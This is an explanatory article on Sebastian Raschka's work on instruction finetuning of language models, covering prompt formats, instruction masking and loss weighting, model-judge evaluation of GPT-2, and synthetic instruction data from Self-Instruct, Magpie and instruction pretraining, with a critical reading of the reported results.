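# Sebastian Raschka on instruction finetuning and synthetic instruction data

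## What is instruction finetuning, and how does Raschka test it?

Sebastian Raschka is a machine-learning researcher and author who writes about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He was a professor of statistics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, joined the start-up Lightning AI in 2022 and left about three years later to work for himself. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote several articles, most of them for his newsletter Ahead of AI, on how these models learn to follow instructions. *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives* (June 2023) discusses how much data this takes, and *Optimizing LLMs From a Dataset Perspective* (September 2023) returns to the subject of data. His next two articles were about LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources. *Finetuning LLMs with LoRA and QLoRA* (October 2023), published by Lightning AI, records his experiments,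 and *Practical Tips for Finetuning LLMs Using LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)* (November 2023) lists lessons. *LLM Research Insights* (2024) covers papers from May 2024, and *Instruction Pretraining LLMs* came out that July. By then he had also finished Chapter 7 of his book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, in which he codes the whole procedure and scores the result.

### From predicting text to following instructions

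A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model that Raschka uses in the book, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until these predictions fit a very large body of ordinary text.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For language models this is the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next. Over N tokens it is:

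loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t, given all tokens before t)

A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero. Raschka's Chapter 7 training run starts at a loss of roughly 3.8 and ends at roughly 0.66, which correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 2 percent and 52 percent on the correct token.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the code notebook for his chapter *Finetuning To Follow Instructions*, Raschka instructs the GPT-2 base model to put "The chef cooks the meal every day" into the passive voice. The model repeats the sentence unchanged and then begins to copy the instruction.

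Instruction finetuning, also called supervised finetuning, is further training of a base model on instruction-response pairs. Each pair has an instruction, sometimes an extra input text, and the desired output. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but Raschka explains that the model now has the whole instruction and input as context when it predicts the response. Developers often add a later stage in which people rank competing answers and the model trains on the rankings, which Raschka mostly leaves out of these articles.

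Before training, the code has to turn each pair into a single piece of text. Chapter 7 uses the prompt format of Alpaca, a model and dataset from early 2023. One of Raschka's examples comes out like this:

| Part of the text | Content in this example | Does it change between examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lines | "Below is an instruction that describes a task", then a request for a suitable response | No |
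| Section headed "Instruction" | Identify the correct spelling of the following word. | Yes |
| Section headed "Input" | Ocassion | Yes, and the section disappears if there is no input |
| Section headed "Response" | The correct spelling is 'Occasion.' | Yes; in testing, the model has to produce this part |

The format looks odd to people used to chatbots because it doesn't accommodate a conversation. Giles Thomas, a software engineer who worked through the whole book on his blog, suggests in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25* (2025) that people thought in terms of one request and one reply because early models could process only short texts (1,024 tokens for GPT-2).

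The training targets are the input text shifted by one position, so the correct prediction at each position is the next token. For an example with the tokens 7, 8 and 9, the code adds an end-of-text token, and the targets become 8, 9 and end-of-text. The code pads shorter examples in a batch with more end-of-text tokens so that all have the same length. It keeps the first end-of-text target, which teaches the model where a response should stop, and replaces the later ones with −100, a value ignored by the loss function in PyTorch, the software library Raschka uses. The same value can also exclude the instruction's tokens from the loss (instruction masking), which the notebook leaves as an exercise.

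Two datasets recur in Raschka's articles. The Alpaca dataset consists of about 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Raschka reported in *Large Language Models 3.0* that Stanford researchers obtained them by querying OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", is a set of 1,000 pairs that researchers selected by hand. The name also refers to the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that they trained on it.

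### What each stage contributes

Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, and instruction finetuning mainly changes how it behaves. He offers it in the November 2023 article, in reply to a question about adapting models to specialist fields, though he says he has no good answer to that question. In the article on the papers of May 2024, he calls the idea a common intuition and points to a result consistent with it.

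That result concerns LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of finetuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. Full finetuning learns a change to every entry of a weight matrix W, while LoRA learns two thin matrices A and B and uses W + AB. If W has 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns, the full change has 200 million entries, while A and B together have 240,000 if their inner dimension, the rank, is 8. LoRA therefore has much less capacity to store new information.

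Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full finetuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a study of programming and mathematics with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. LoRA learned less than full finetuning on programming, and Raschka notes that the gap was wider when the models trained on additional raw text than when they trained on instructions. One would expect this pattern if new knowledge needs capacity and new behaviour needs little. But the support is indirect, because the comparison shows that a small change to the weights can achieve much of the effect of instruction finetuning, not that instruction finetuning leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Raschka also passes on a reader's objection that the LoRA runs did not update the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, and this may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

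Another paper on his list for that month addresses the question more directly. Gekhman and colleagues found that supervised finetuning can teach models new facts, but the models learned them more slowly than facts they already had. The more new facts the models learned, the more often they produced false statements.

For the October 2023 article, Raschka finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Alpaca with LoRA and measured it on a handful of standard tests, including sums with two-digit and four-digit numbers. He reported for Lightning AI that, with the default settings, the finetuned model was much worse at arithmetic than the base model. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 also did worse than the base model on arithmetic. Raschka hypothesized that Alpaca contains few or no arithmetic tasks and that the model unlearned the skill while training on other things.

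Raschka wrote in November that he could not tell without further work whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the ability to use it when asked in that form. Either loss could produce the same wrong sum. One later run suggests that the damage was not inevitable. With a much larger LoRA rank (256 instead of 8) and LoRA applied to all layers, the model finetuned on Alpaca did worse than the base model only on four-digit sums. The rule of thumb is therefore a fair guide to what instruction data is for, but finetuning on a narrow set of instructions can still take away something the model gained in pretraining.

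### The test bench in Chapter 7

Raschka can try a variation quickly with the set-up from his book, which he presents as a teaching set-up. It uses GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model small enough to run on a laptop. The model has 355 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the Llama 2 model in his LoRA experiments. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million, was too weak to give reasonable answers after instruction finetuning.

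Raschka prepared a dataset of 1,100 instruction-response pairs for the chapter. Most of the ones he prints are short schoolbook exercises, such as finding an antonym or rewriting a sentence with a simile. He uses 935 pairs for training, 55 for validation (checking the loss on unseen examples during training) and 110 for the final test. He trains the model for two epochs (passes over the 935 pairs) in batches of eight. This took him less than a minute on a graphics processor and just under 16 minutes on the main processor of a MacBook Air.

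| Point in training | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.83 | 3.76 |
| After about five batches | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| End of first epoch | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| End of second epoch | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Much of the early drop in loss probably comes from the prompt's fixed wording. Every example opens with the same lines, which the baseline run counts in the loss and a model can learn to predict almost at once. In the second epoch, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss barely moves. Raschka reads this as slight overfitting, meaning the model has begun to memorise its training examples instead of getting better at new ones. Thomas once ran five epochs by accident and saw the validation loss climb steadily after the second.

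Even so, the model's behaviour clearly changed. After one epoch, it rewrote the sentence about the chef as "The meal is prepared every day by the chef", and after two it used the correct verb, "cooked".

Scoring is harder, because a good answer can take many forms. Raschka uses a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. His judge is the instruction-finetuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which he runs on his own machine with a program called Ollama. For each of the 110 test questions, the judge receives the instruction, the reference answer and GPT-2's answer, and returns a whole-number score from 0 to 100.

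Raschka prints three scored answers in full. "The car is as fast as a bullet" got 85 as a simile, where the reference answer used lightning. An answer that named cumulus instead of cumulonimbus as the typical thunderstorm cloud got 40. Naming Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* got 95, with points taken off, according to Llama 3's explanation, because a full sentence was more than the question needed. Llama 3 also referred to the GPT-2 answer as "my own response". The scores reflect correctness, style, Llama 3's preferences and what GPT-2 learned in pretraining, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the answers are right.

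The baseline, a finetuned GPT-2, averaged 50.32. Raschka gives 58.51 for the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters and 82.65 for its instruction-finetuned version. The Llama 3 base model, which is larger and newer, thus beat the finetuned GPT-2 by eight points without instruction finetuning, so scores on this test are at least as sensitive to the choice of base model as to the finetuning. The 82.65 needs some caution because the judge runs on the same model that wrote the answers.

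To make these scores more repeatable, Raschka fixes the random seed and sets the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. But he warns that Ollama is not fully deterministic across operating systems, so readers may get slightly different scores. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 26* (2025), Thomas reports an average of 48.95, which differs from the book's by 1.37 points. He got the same average when he repeated the scoring on his own machine. His training losses had also differed slightly from the book's, so the gap may come from the finetuned model, the judge or both.

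A gap of that size matters because the variations Raschka tests change the score by similar amounts. In *Chapter 7 Exercise solutions*, he replaces the Alpaca prompt format with the shorter one used by Microsoft's Phi-3 models. This cuts training time by about 17 percent and gives a score of 48.87, within a tenth of a point of what Thomas got with the recipe unchanged. Raschka sensibly describes the result as in the same ballpark. With instruction masking, he gets 47.73.

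The small test set adds further uncertainty. Raschka publishes the average score but not the spread of the individual scores. If their standard deviation were 30 points, which is plausible given marks like 40 and 95, the standard error of an average over 110 questions would be 30/√110, or about 2.9 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error somewhat, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. It would still take several runs with different random seeds to tell whether a difference of one or two points was meaningful. Raschka repeated his default LoRA run on Llama 2 three times and found the results very consistent, but the Chapter 7 scores come from single runs.

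He also prints a suggestion from a reader, Ayoosh Kathuria, for improving the judging by using a scale of 1 to 5 with a written description of what earns each score. Raschka says this gives more accurate and less noisy evaluations. The 50.32 still comes from the original prompt, which uses a scale of 0 to 100 and specifies only that 100 is the best score.

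## Should the model also be trained to predict the instruction?

In Raschka's baseline run, the loss covers every token of an example, including the instruction, which the user provides in real use. With instruction masking, the model still reads the instruction but is no longer trained to predict it.

### What masking changes

Suppose the prompt (the instruction, any input and the fixed wording around them) has m tokens and the response has n. Number all the tokens in order, from x(1) to x(m+n). The first token has nothing before it, so the predictions start with the second:

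without masking: loss = −1/(m + n − 1) × Σ log p(x(t), given all tokens before t), for t = 2 to m + n

with masking: loss = −1/n × Σ log p(x(t), given all tokens before t), for t = m + 1 to m + n

Both formulas have the same terms for the response. Masking drops the prompt's terms and divides by a smaller number, so each response token has more influence on the update.

Raschka's notebook includes a worked example with the instruction "Sort the following list in alphabetical order" and the input "Zebra, Elephant, Crocodile". The example has 64 target positions after padding to the length of its batch. His code masks 46 of them as instruction and 2 as padding, which leaves 16 unmasked. The table breaks these numbers down by counting the tokens he prints. Its last column shows a third option, masking only the fixed text of the prompt format, which Raschka thought of while drawing a figure of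 the other two.

| Part of the text | Target positions | Counted without masking | Counted with masking | Counted if only fixed text is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening lines and "Instruction" heading | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| The instruction itself | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| "Input" heading | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The input itself | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| "Response" heading | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The answer | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
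| End-of-text token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 62 | 16 | 27 |

The answer and its end-of-text token make up 16 percent of the positions counted in the loss without masking and 63 percent with it. The other six positions left after masking are the fixed "Response" heading. GPT-2 has to generate this heading at test time, so anyone who also masked it would have to add it to the test prompts.

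### Common practice and the case for masking

In his article on the papers of May 2024, Raschka describes masking as common practice. The finetuning libraries LitGPT (from Lightning AI) and Axolotl applied it by default. Hugging Face's library did not, though users could switch it on with an add-on. Raschka was using masking in the draft of Chapter 7 and thinking of turning it into an exercise, which he later did.

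Whether Hugging Face's trainer masks the prompt by default now depends on how the user stores the data. If the dataset keeps prompts and completions in separate fields, the trainer leaves the prompt out of the loss, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. If each example is a single text or a list of chat messages, the loss covers the full sequence, according to *sft trainer*, a 2026 copy of the documentation. Masking remains standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it on the grounds that loss on the prompt "wastes gradient signal" and can make a model memorise prompts.

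Raschka cites an appendix of *QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced a way to run LoRA on a compressed base model, as evidence in favour of masking. *QLoRA* finetuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on up to 52,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets, with and without masking, and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Masking scored higher on all four datasets, averaging 38.6 against 37.5. The gap was 0.9 points on Alpaca and at most 1.8 on any dataset.

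As Raschka notes, this comparison doesn't show how the models would do as chatbots, because the authors tested them only on MMLU. Their own practice also varied, and they included the users' messages when training on OpenAssistant, the dataset of human conversations behind their best chatbot.

### The case against masking

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) compared the two approaches much more broadly. Shi, Yang and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on seven datasets and tested it on 21 benchmarks. Eighteen are traditional tasks such as multiple-choice questions, translation and programming, and a language model scores the other three. One of these, AlpacaEval 1.0, measures how often GPT-4 rates the finetuned model's answer above one from text-davinci-003, the model that generated the Alpaca dataset.

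| Training set (number of examples) | Instruction length ÷ response length | Mean of 18 tasks, masked → unmasked | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate (%), masked → unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS, chosen for MMLU (13,533) | 26.3 | 47.18 → 47.84 | 4.42 → 9.78 |
| LESS, chosen for TyDiQA (13,533) | 5.9 | 48.21 → 48.70 | 5.12 → 10.10 |
| LESS, chosen for BBH (13,533) | 3.3 | 48.28 → 49.15 | 36.20 → 44.15 |
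| AlpaGasus Dolly (2,996) | 0.64 | 46.58 → 48.95 | 13.42 → 15.11 |
| AlpaGasus Alpaca (5,305) | 0.57 | 45.29 → 47.47 | 16.29 → 19.52 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly (9,229) | 0.30 | 45.54 → 48.00 | 21.54 → 30.77 |
| LIMA (1,030) | 0.09 | 48.79 → 49.60 | 33.06 → 32.94 |

(LESS and AlpaGasus are methods for selecting good examples from larger datasets.)

Training without masking raised the mean on the 18 tasks for every dataset and the AlpacaEval win rate for all but LIMA. The effect was in the same direction with a larger Llama 2 and with OPT, an older model from Meta. But the base model had scored 49.32 on the 18 tasks before any finetuning, and only the unmasked LIMA run beat that. So on these tasks, not masking mostly reduced the damage done by finetuning. The paper's headline improvement of over 100 percent on AlpacaEval is a rise in win rate from 4.42 to 9.78 percent, which means the better model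 still loses about nine comparisons in ten.

The effect also looks smaller in extra results that Shi and colleagues produced for their reviewers. When they trained on randomly chosen subsets of the source datasets instead of carefully selected ones, leaving the instruction unmasked raised the mean on the 18 tasks by only 0.5 to 0.9 points.

Shi and colleagues report that their approach helps most when instructions are long and responses are short, and when there are few training examples. To test the effect of dataset size, they drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from a large dataset, Tulu V2, and kept instructions about ten times as long as responses. The smaller the sample, the more AlpacaEval scores improved. The approach made little difference on LIMA, which has only about 1,000 examples but very long responses, so a small dataset isn't enough by itself.

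The evidence for the length condition is less consistent. The two datasets whose win rates roughly doubled have long instructions and short responses. But the largest gain in percentage points came from the bigger Dolly set, where responses are over three times as long as instructions. On the 18 traditional tasks, the three AlpaGasus sets gained most, and all three have instructions shorter than their responses.

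Their explanation is overfitting. A short response gives the model few tokens to learn from, and it can soon memorise them. Including the instruction gives it more varied text to predict. Several measurements fit this explanation. Measured on the responses alone, the unmasked LIMA model's loss was higher than the masked model's on the training data (1.45 against 1.37) but lower on unseen examples from Tulu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). For all seven datasets, the unmasked models' answers to training questions also overlapped less with the reference answers. Raschka gives the same explanation and calls it plausible.

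Raschka was "positively surprised" that the simpler method did better, and summed up the paper as finding that not masking tends to work better. The conference version is more reserved. In it, Shi and colleagues added a statement, absent from their earlier preprint, that they do not propose their method as a replacement for current finetuning.

A reader also questioned Raschka's account of which tokens the paper leaves out of the loss. Raschka had written that it masks only special tokens, such as the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. The reader quoted the paper as "excluding any prompt template tokens", and Raschka replied that this meant only the special tokens. The paper's definition is broader. Its formula multiplies each term by 0 if the token belongs to the prompt template and by 1 otherwise, so "static template tokens" don't count. Its only examples are the turn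 markers, so the two descriptions may cover the same tokens in the format used in the experiments.

They differ for the Alpaca format, whose template consists of ordinary sentences and headings. Applying the formula to that format would give the last column of the first table, which is the third option that Raschka described as unexplored. His own baseline counts all the fixed text, so it isn't quite the method that Shi and colleagues tested.

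### Raschka's own comparison

Raschka's model scored 47.73 with masking, against 50.32 for the baseline. He calls this slightly worse and consistent with Shi and colleagues' findings. They would predict such a result for data like his, which has 935 training examples and mostly short answers.

But the comparison is weak evidence. The gap of 2.59 points is smaller than the likely standard error of a single average on this small test set, and each method apparently had only one training run. Even if masking made no difference, the baseline would score higher in about half of such comparisons.

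Raschka got a score of 48.87 with the Phi-3 prompt format and accepted it as equivalent to the baseline. He sees no inherent reason why either format should be better. The masked score is closer to the Phi-3 score than the Phi-3 score is to the baseline, so it is hard to dismiss only one of these differences as noise.

The training losses also suggest overfitting, but only weakly. With masking, the training loss ended at 0.14 and the validation loss at 0.73, a wider gap than in the baseline run. But the two runs average over different tokens, and the baseline includes fixed text that lowers both of its losses. Masking also saved almost no time (1.77 minutes against 1.80), because the model still processes the whole prompt.

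Raschka wrote that he had tried both approaches in the past without seeing a clear winner, and had usually adjusted other settings instead. Answering a question under his July 2024 article, he called masking a hyperparameter, a setting to choose by experiment. He said neither choice was universally better, and that any benefit depends on the size of the dataset and the lengths of its texts. This answer is a better summary of the evidence than his remark in the notebook.

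### Weights between zero and one

The loss on the instruction tokens can also be multiplied by a weight between 0 (masking) and 1 (no masking). When a reader suggested this, Raschka thought it would make sense but need experiments. He added that it would be easy with the weight argument of PyTorch's loss function. But that argument assigns weights to entries in the vocabulary rather than positions in the text, so the code would have to compute each token's loss and apply the weights separately.

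OpenAI had already offered such a setting to customers who finetuned its models, with a default of 0.01, and removed it in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no study behind OpenAI's advice on the setting and ran one. Huerta-Enochian finetuned two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three versions of the Alpaca data, using ten values of the setting, and tested each of the 60 resulting models on 13 benchmarks. In two versions of the data, the responses are several times as long as the prompts. For the third, which has short responses, Huerta-Enochian swapped the prompts and responses in the long examples, so that the model had to predict the instruction from the answer.

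The weight had no detectable effect with the longer responses but clearly mattered with the short ones, where a fitted curve gave a best overall value of about 0.24. The best value also depended on the test. It was between 0.01 and 0.1 for most multiple-choice and short-answer tests, where the choice changed scores by less than two points. When a model judge scored longer answers, weights near 1 did best, and scores varied by around 20 points. Memorisation fell only when the weight was above about 0.1, which supports the overfitting explanation. Each setting had a single run, but the result agrees with Raschka's view that the lengths matter, and it suggests that users of ordinary Alpaca data do not need to adjust the setting.

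Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the response's weight as well. They tried 35 combinations of weights on each of the 15 pairings of five models and three datasets, which produced 525 finetuned models, and averaged each one's scores on five benchmarks. Ordinary masking was not the best combination for any pairing, and counting everything equally was best for one. The best combination beat ordinary masking by 6.55 percent on average.

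These results are weaker evidence against masking than they seem. If only chance separated the 35 combinations, any given one would have about a 65 percent probability of winning in none of the 15 pairings. Picking the best of 35 by its test scores also guarantees an apparent gain, and that gain was below 3 percent in more than half of the pairings.

Some of the gain can't come from balancing the instruction against the response. For Mistral-7B on Tulu V2, the best combination gave the instruction a weight of zero, as ordinary masking does, and only lowered the weight of the response. That multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which acts at most like a change in the learning rate, yet the score was 1.57 percent higher. Six of the 15 pairings gained more than 10 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained the models further on ranked answers,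 the weights they had picked beforehand kept an average advantage of 2.44 percent.

They also found that the best instruction weight was higher for datasets with relatively long responses, the reverse of what the two 2024 studies would suggest. But this is based on a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, the weakest positive value possible with three untied points. More usefully, they found that the best weight varied with the benchmark, from 0.17 on average for a set of hard reasoning tasks to 0.48 for a test of following precise instructions. They conclude that no values work best everywhere, which agrees with Raschka and adds the model's purpose to his list of things that matter.

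Newer work also tests leaving part of the response out of the loss. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to give an answer first and then a justification, and compares computing the loss on both with computing it on the justification alone. Excluding the answer from the loss did better in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. These results are averages over three random seeds, a check that Raschka's comparison lacks.

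Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, and their developers face a similar choice. Earlier models usually hid only response tokens during instruction finetuning. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose finetuning also hides prompt tokens, as in pretraining. Its developers also changed how they join examples together, so the paper doesn't show how much training on the instruction contributes.

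## Can language models write their own instruction data?

Writing thousands of good instruction-response pairs takes people a long time, and Raschka describes data labelling as an old bottleneck in machine learning. In his September 2023 article, he explains two methods that leave much of the writing to a language model.

### Self-Instruct and backtranslation

Self-Instruct dates from December 2022. Raschka describes it in four stages:

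1. People write a pool of seed instructions (175 in the original), and the program draws samples from it.
2. A pretrained model such as GPT-3 determines the category of a new task.
3. The model writes a response to the new instruction.
4. The program prunes and filters the results before adding them to the pool.

His list doesn't mention where the new instruction comes from. The model writes that too, after seeing examples from the pool.

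Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* classes Self-Instruct as self-improvement because the model is trained on data it generated itself. In distillation, a different and usually stronger model generates the data. Alpaca used the Self-Instruct procedure for distillation, since an OpenAI model generated the data used to finetune Meta's LLaMA.

Instruction backtranslation instead starts from a text that could serve as a response and has a model write an instruction to fit it. Raschka reports that models refined this way did better than models trained on distilled datasets like Alpaca.

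*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that crowd workers gave high ratings to models trained on another model's output, though these models had mostly picked up the other model's style and not its factual accuracy. Raschka therefore advises testing such models extra carefully. The same caution applies to scores from model judges.

### Magpie: instructions without seeds

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, proposed a method that needs no seed instructions. They argue that when a model sees seed examples, its new instructions often come out too similar to them. Their method relies on the fixed markers that separate the messages in a chat model's input:

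1. The program gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model has learned to continue text in this format, so it writes something a user might ask.
2. The program puts this instruction into the complete chat format, and the same model answers it.
3. After many repetitions, the program filters the pairs, using measures such as quality, difficulty and similarity to other instructions.

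The model thus samples from two probability distributions:

instruction ~ p(text | opening of the user's turn)

response ~ p(text | opening of the user's turn, instruction, opening of the assistant's turn)

Xu and colleagues report that the first step produces good instructions even when the model was finetuned with instruction masking, and so was not trained to predict the user's messages at that stage. They hypothesise that such models keep an implicit memory of the instructions they have seen, but leave the question open.

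Xu and colleagues applied the method to two chat versions of Llama 3. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 3 million instruction-response pairs (Magpie-Air), and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 1 million (Magpie-Pro). On four graphics processors, the smaller model wrote its 3 million instructions in about an hour and a half, then spent 50 hours on the responses. They put the cost at $0.12 per thousand pairs for Air and $1.10 for Pro.

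They then filtered each set to 300,000 pairs and finetuned the Llama 3 8B base model on them. The table compares the results with some of their other runs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give the percentage of questions on which a GPT judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length. GSM8K contains school maths problems with known answers.

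| Finetuning data for Llama 3 8B | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 7.21 | 4.0 | not given |
| WildChat (people's chats with GPT models) | 652,000 | 14.62 | 8.7 | 48.75 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (a mixture of datasets) | 1 million | 12.89 | 8.2 | 67.02 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66 | 14.9 | 52.24 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.08 | 18.9 | 47.92 |
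| Meta's own data (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.92 | 20.6 | 71.72 |

The comparison with Self-Instruct is the most informative because the same chat model generated both that dataset and Magpie-Air. Magpie-Air is three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since GenQA, another synthetic dataset, has 6.47 million examples and reached only 9.05 on AlpacaEval 2.

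Without further training on ranked answers, Magpie-Pro gave the best chat scores of any dataset, but on the maths benchmark GSM8K it did slightly worse than WildChat and far worse than OpenHermes. The warning about imitation models is a reason to check for this kind of gap. Xu and colleagues blame the small share of reasoning tasks in their data. When they added 150,000 pairs on maths, code and reasoning, the GSM8K score rose to 63.08, so missing material was indeed much of the problem. Meta's model still scored much higher.

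Raschka reported in July 2024 that the Magpie data produced a better model than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which he called "the original Llama 2 8B Instruct model", though no such model exists. The claim holds for Magpie-Pro on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.2 after correcting for answer length, so longer answers account for much of it.

He also wrote that Meta had used 100 million samples for its model, compared with Magpie's 300,000. Xu and colleagues put Meta's figure at over 10 million. Either comparison is misleading, because Meta had already finetuned the models that wrote the Magpie data. Magpie passes on some of the results of that training, which someone still has to do first.

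### Raschka's reimplementation

Raschka was sceptical of Magpie at first, so he built a version himself with Llama 3 8B and Ollama, which he also uses for his model judge. "It really works!" he wrote, adding that it ran fine on a MacBook Air. He called Magpie a fascinating and practical exploit without much new research insight, and said he would consider using it to build general-purpose instruction datasets.

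Manuel Romero adapted Raschka's notebook to produce data in Spanish. The resulting script, *Create dataset with magpie technique and ollama server* (2024), shows how little code the method needs. It sends the model the opening of a user's turn, keeps the first non-empty line of the reply as the instruction, and then sends that line back as an ordinary question. Keeping a single line is crude, because if the model wrote a request to summarise a passage and then the passage, the script would discard the passage. Romero generated 5,000 Spanish samples with each of three models, and basic filtering left 4,231 from Llama 3 8B but only 3,282 from the smaller Phi-3 mini.

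Plausible pairs written by a model may not be good training data. In his article, Raschka doesn't report training a model on his own Magpie output, and the folder for this work in *LLMs-from-scratch*, his book's code repository, has no training script. It contains a data file named after Llama 3 and two notebooks, the second of which refines existing datasets. The folder's description, *Generating Datasets for Instruction Finetuning*, presents everything in it as utility code for producing data. He could quickly have finetuned GPT-2 on Magpie pairs with the set-up from Chapter 7 and compared the score with his baseline, but the evidence that Magpie data makes better models comes from Xu and colleagues.

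Raschka would also have liked to see how Alpaca compared with the two Magpie sets on quality. The Self-Instruct run in the table is the nearest substitute, since it uses Alpaca's general procedure with a newer model.

### Instruction pretraining

Magpie's responses can draw only on what the chat model learned in training. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead generated instruction-response pairs from the raw text of a pretraining corpus and added them to that corpus. A base model is then trained on questions and answers about a text right after the text itself.

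A finetuned version of Mistral 7B, called the instruction synthesizer, writes the pairs. It was trained on existing datasets that combine a passage with tasks about it, such as HotpotQA, which has questions about Wikipedia passages. The loss was computed only on the pairs, not the passages. For each new text, the synthesizer writes about five pairs of roughly 52 tokens each. In later rounds, its input also includes earlier texts and their pairs, which makes it more likely to keep to the same kind of task. These texts and pairs are joined into one long training example.

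For pretraining from scratch, Cheng and colleagues took 200 million web texts (about 100 billion tokens) and had the synthesizer process a fifth of them. This produced 200 million pairs, or about 10 billion tokens. They compared three ways of training a 500-million-parameter model: on raw text only, on raw text mixed with the synthesizer's own training data, and on the text with synthetic pairs (which also included that training data). At 1.3 billion parameters, they reported only the first and third. These are the averages of the nine benchmark scores they list:

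| Pretraining data | 500M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | 45.1 | 48.6 |
| Raw text and the synthesizer's training data | 44.4 | not reported |
| Text with synthetic pairs | 46.6 | 49.7 |

Instruction pretraining had the highest score on seven of the nine benchmarks at each size. The gains are modest, though, and the lead over the mixed data depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the mixed-data model did unusually badly (46.8 against 62.0 for instruction pretraining). Without BoolQ, that lead falls from 2.2 points to 0.6, while the gain over raw text alone shrinks less, from 1.5 points to 1.1.

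Raschka's article contains a mistake about this comparison. He wrote that the instruction-pretrained model had seen more tokens than the ordinary one because of the added pairs, and that this was why the researchers included the mixed-data model. Cheng and colleagues pointed out in a comment that they always compare models trained on the same number of tokens. Raschka added a sentence saying so but left the original claim in place, so the article now contradicts itself. The correction makes the result a little stronger, because the synthetic pairs replaced raw text and still improved the average.

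He also concluded that the pairs help because they relate to the raw text, since adding just any instruction data helped less. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the amount of instruction data could also explain the difference. The synthesizer's training data comes to only 0.2 billion tokens, which the instruction pretraining run repeated four times, while the synthetic pairs come to about 10 billion tokens.

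The synthetic answers contain many errors. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 check a sample of 500 texts, it judged 77.5 percent of the responses accurate for the general corpus, 69.8 percent for financial text, and 86.2 percent for biomedical text. Having a source text for each answer evidently doesn't prevent mistakes, and a model trained on the pairs may learn some of them.

Raschka thought most practitioners would care more about continual pretraining, the further pretraining of an existing model on text from a new field. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the Llama 3 8B base model, using financial news and abstracts from the medical database PubMed. They mixed general instruction data into both kinds of continued training, and also trained the model on those instructions alone. Each column of the table averages five tests.

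| Model and further training | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| General instructions and raw text from the field | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions and text with synthetic pairs | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 63.9 | 71.9 |

Raschka says instruction pretraining clearly outperforms ordinary pretraining, and the averages support this. But he doesn't discuss the second row, which comes from a separate experiment in the paper. It shows that general instructions alone account for more than half of the improvement over the original model in both fields. Adding raw text from the field to those instructions didn't improve scores on these tests, while adding text with synthetic pairs raised them by 2.7 points in biomedicine and 1.4 in finance.

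Raschka supposed that the 70-billion-parameter model was included to show that small specialised models can beat larger general ones. The smaller model beat it by 2.8 points in finance, but the whole lead came from ConvFinQA, a test of numerical reasoning about financial reports. The larger model scored higher in biomedicine.

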